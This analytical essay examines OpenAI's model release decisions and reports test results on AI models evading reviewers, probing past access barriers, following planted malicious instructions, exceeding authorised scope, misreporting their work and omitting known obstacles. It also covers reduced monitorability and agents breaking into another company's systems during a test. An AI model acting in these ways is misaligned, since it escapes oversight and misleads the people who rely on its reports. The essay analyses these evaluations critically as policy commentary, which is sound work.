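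| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round a reviewer that had denied a command | 5% | 0% |
| Looked for a way past a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Followed improper instructions on a simulated message board | 52% | 0% |
| Harmful side effects in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| The same, with the confirmation rules that users get by default | 8.0% | 3.0% |
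| Estimated success of hidden malicious instructions, 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% |

Astra also did better on honesty. In coding tasks designed to elicit false claims from models about their work, Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra. When a search tool was broken, Sol failed to disclose this ten times as often.

Most of these tests are deliberately hard, and OpenAI ran many of them without the safeguards that protect users, so the percentages don't describe everyday use. In the two rows on office work, confirmation rules that require approval before consequential actions reduce Astra's advantage over Sol from 15.4 points to 5.0. The smaller figure is more relevant to a gate that covers the whole product.

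OpenAI claims that Astra is a Pareto improvement over the older model, Sol, on requests that might be harmful, because it handled harmful requests more safely and refused harmless ones less often. Any positive weighting of those two measures would therefore favour Astra.

The system card reports that, on images, Astra scored lower than Sol for hateful content. OpenAI dismissed the regression as not statistically significant, which is the reasoning of the no-detected-harm rule. The loss may well be trivial, but readers can't tell without its lower confidence bound.

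OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also states that Astra is less monitorable than Sol, meaning that people and programs reading its written reasoning are less likely to notice misbehaviour. OpenAI released Astra anyway, with additional monitoring of every task in which customers' copies use tools.

If OpenAI had listed monitorability as a protected behaviour with a narrow margin, Astra would probably have failed. The company instead weighed the loss against better behaviour and stronger safeguards. That may have been the right choice, since Sol was far more likely to ignore restrictions in these tests. But as in the Codex comparison, a loss of monitorability makes the other gains less certain, and a weighted sum of the measures would not reflect this.

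### The update that OpenAI withheld

In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* reports that the model wrote better than GPT-6 Astra, handled complex jobs on its own, and showed less "laziness", the industry's word for stopping short or taking an easy way out.

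GPT-6.1 Astra did worse at staying within the scope of what the user had authorised and at being honest about its own work. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* describes a model that could carry on without asking permission and sometimes turned to outside tools when that could be unsafe. Mother Jones' *OpenAI cancels its advanced model launch, then heads to lunch with Trump* (2026) reports that the model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about which steps it had and had not taken.

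OpenAI's decision matches the constrained rule that rejected the invented candidate B: gains in diligence did not buy off losses in scope and honesty.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization", according to LBC's *OpenAI scraps rollout of latest model amid safety concerns*. A "bar" suggests a fixed floor, while the reports describe losses relative to GPT-6 Astra, which suggests a non-inferiority margin. The two criteria can lead to different release decisions, depending on how far above the floor GPT-6 Astra was.

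Jain also said that OpenAI sets an extremely high bar for the models it ships to users. The company planned to find the cause of the regression and hoped to build later GPT-6 models on the same base. It published no figures for the losses.

GPT-5.6 and GPT-6.1 Astra were both worse than their predecessors at keeping within what the user wanted, yet OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. GPT-6.1 Astra may have regressed further, and it also had the problem with honesty. The standard may also have changed. Between the two decisions, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* that it afterwards strengthened its alignment training "and thresholds". Raising a threshold between candidates is legitimate, and an incident like this is a good reason to do it. But since neither the old nor the new threshold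 is public, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether GPT-5.6 would have passed the later one.

### What OpenAI released next

In October, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, a smaller model from the same generation. It too reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, and OpenAI kept the protections it had built for GPT-6 Astra. Compared with GPT-5.6 Terra, it was more likely to stay within scope and to be honest about what had blocked it, and it cost half as much per token. On prompts designed to induce mistakes, its error rate at low reasoning effort fell from 53.6% to 16.7%.

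We can learn little from Terra about how OpenAI makes trade-offs. The candidate beats the incumbent on benefit, behaviour and cost in these results, so it would pass almost any sensible release rule. Terra does show that OpenAI doesn't decide whether to release a model on the Critical threshold alone.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months after cancelling the Astra release it replaced. By OpenAI's own measurements, the new model was clearly better than GPT-6 Astra. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) gives a gain of 5.2 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost. Prices per token fell by 20%.

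The results on behaviour were mixed. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section called "Blocker Deception". According to the card's summary, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". An office assistant with this fault might deliver a sales report without mentioning that it could not open one of the files.

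In September OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1, which reported its work less honestly than GPT-6 Astra. In November it released GPT-6.2, which was also worse than Astra on one kind of honest reporting. Several rules fit both decisions. Under a constrained rule, GPT-6.1 might have exceeded the allowed margin while GPT-6.2 stayed within it. OpenAI might instead have withheld GPT-6.1 mainly for its failure on scope, whereas GPT-6.2 did about as well as Astra on most tests of agents' behaviour. Or the company might have weighed a similar loss of honesty against larger gains in GPT-6.2. That would mean OpenAI would accept less honesty in return for large enough gains, and users have no way to rule this out.

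OpenAI also found that the new models resisted jailbreaks less well, so it made them refuse more high-risk requests. thezvi thought this solved only part of the problem. The modified models are in effect new candidates, so the other tests need repeating, particularly those that check whether the models refuse harmless requests.

These releases may also show creep. GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, and GPT-6.2 Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-6 Astra in some tests. Measuring the total loss would require comparing GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol.

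### The missing numbers

No major AI company appears to have published a numerical margin for a protected behaviour, the statistical power of its release tests or an order of priority among its measures. Some smaller systems do have numerical limits. The consulting firm's gate for document assistants has a 3-point margin, and Schröder's software has limits for each of its checks.

OpenAI's Astra system card gives 95% confidence intervals for one set of jailbreak tests. It warns readers not to compare most scores across system cards, because graders, policies and test sets change, and it compares Astra with other models in the same document. The scores for older models may come from later versions than the ones OpenAI first launched. That is appropriate for a release decision, which concerns the version in service, but readers can't use the scores to trace a behaviour back to the original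 release.

On HealthBench Professional, a test of clinical questions, the company deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters an answer runs past 2,000. It has not announced a comparable figure for how much honesty an update may lose.

To check the decisions on GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2, outsiders would need the measured loss on each protected behaviour, its confidence bound and the margin, but not the test prompts. As an invented example, suppose the margin for honest reporting was 1 point, and the lower confidence bounds allowed for losses of up to 4 points for GPT-6.1 and 0.8 points for GPT-6.2. GPT-6.1 would fail and GPT-6.2 would pass, so one rule would account for both decisions. If the bounds allowed for losses of up to 4 points for both models, that rule would not account for both decisions, and OpenAI would have to explain what had changed.

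Published limits would also let readers check whether a correction matters. On 22 September, almost three weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI revised the model's HealthBench scores because it had misconfigured the original evaluation. Nothing suggests that the error affected the release, but if OpenAI had stated a limit, anyone could have confirmed this by comparing the revised scores with it.

### Why companies prefer judgement

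OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o episode gives a serious argument against relying on numbers. The measurements looked good, but people who had spent time with the model noticed something the measurements did not show. OpenAI concluded that hard-to-measure signals matter and that its evaluations will not catch everything.

But OpenAI's staff also used judgement when they released the update, since they considered the testers' doubts and decided that users' approval counted for more. The episode supports letting people block a candidate that passes its tests, but not letting them release one that fails.

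With GPT-6.1, the company gave a different reason. "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off," Jain told *The Wall Street Journal*, according to Digital Trends. An agent that keeps going when it meets an obstacle will finish more work than one that gives up, but it will sometimes exceed its authority, which the other never will. Jain said the right balance is hard to find.

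Some of OpenAI's tests show how a careless release rule could mishandle this trade-off. In the test with the denied command, an agent passes if it either finds a safer alternative or simply ends the task, so a model that always quit would score perfectly. A rule that limited unauthorised actions but didn't measure completed work would push developers towards models that do too little work.

However, constrained rules exist for this situation. When the balance is difficult, developers have a reason to choose the rules' limits before they have a finished model and a launch date, which make one answer more convenient than another.

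It is harder to write a rule for what counts as unauthorised. OpenAI says that misbehaviour in coding tasks usually comes from eagerness to finish and from reading instructions too permissively. Reasonable people will disagree about whether a vague request covered a particular action, so grading individual cases takes judgement. A company can still set a limit on how many bad grades a candidate may receive.

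Critics want more explanation and more outside control. thezvi credits OpenAI with plainly reporting GPT-6.2's jailbreak regressions, but asks for more curiosity about why scores fell. He also thinks a score equal to the incumbent's can hide a decline, because tests become more misleading over time and GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising them. That is plausible, though in the Codex comparison the first Astra still had an advantage over Sol when tasks on which either model mentioned a test were excluded. According to Mother Jones, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing new products without safety standards approved by a third party.

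Competition also discourages companies from making binding commitments. In an essay of 30 November 2026, OpenAI said that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards, and that pausing training that September put it at a real competitive disadvantage. According to the Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), OpenAI proposes shared capability thresholds that no company should pass without showing that its safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI favours setting the thresholds using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations.

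These would again be fixed conditions, with no comparison to an incumbent. But OpenAI wants the first threshold's criteria to focus on whether people can still monitor the models, which became harder in both of its latest Astra releases.
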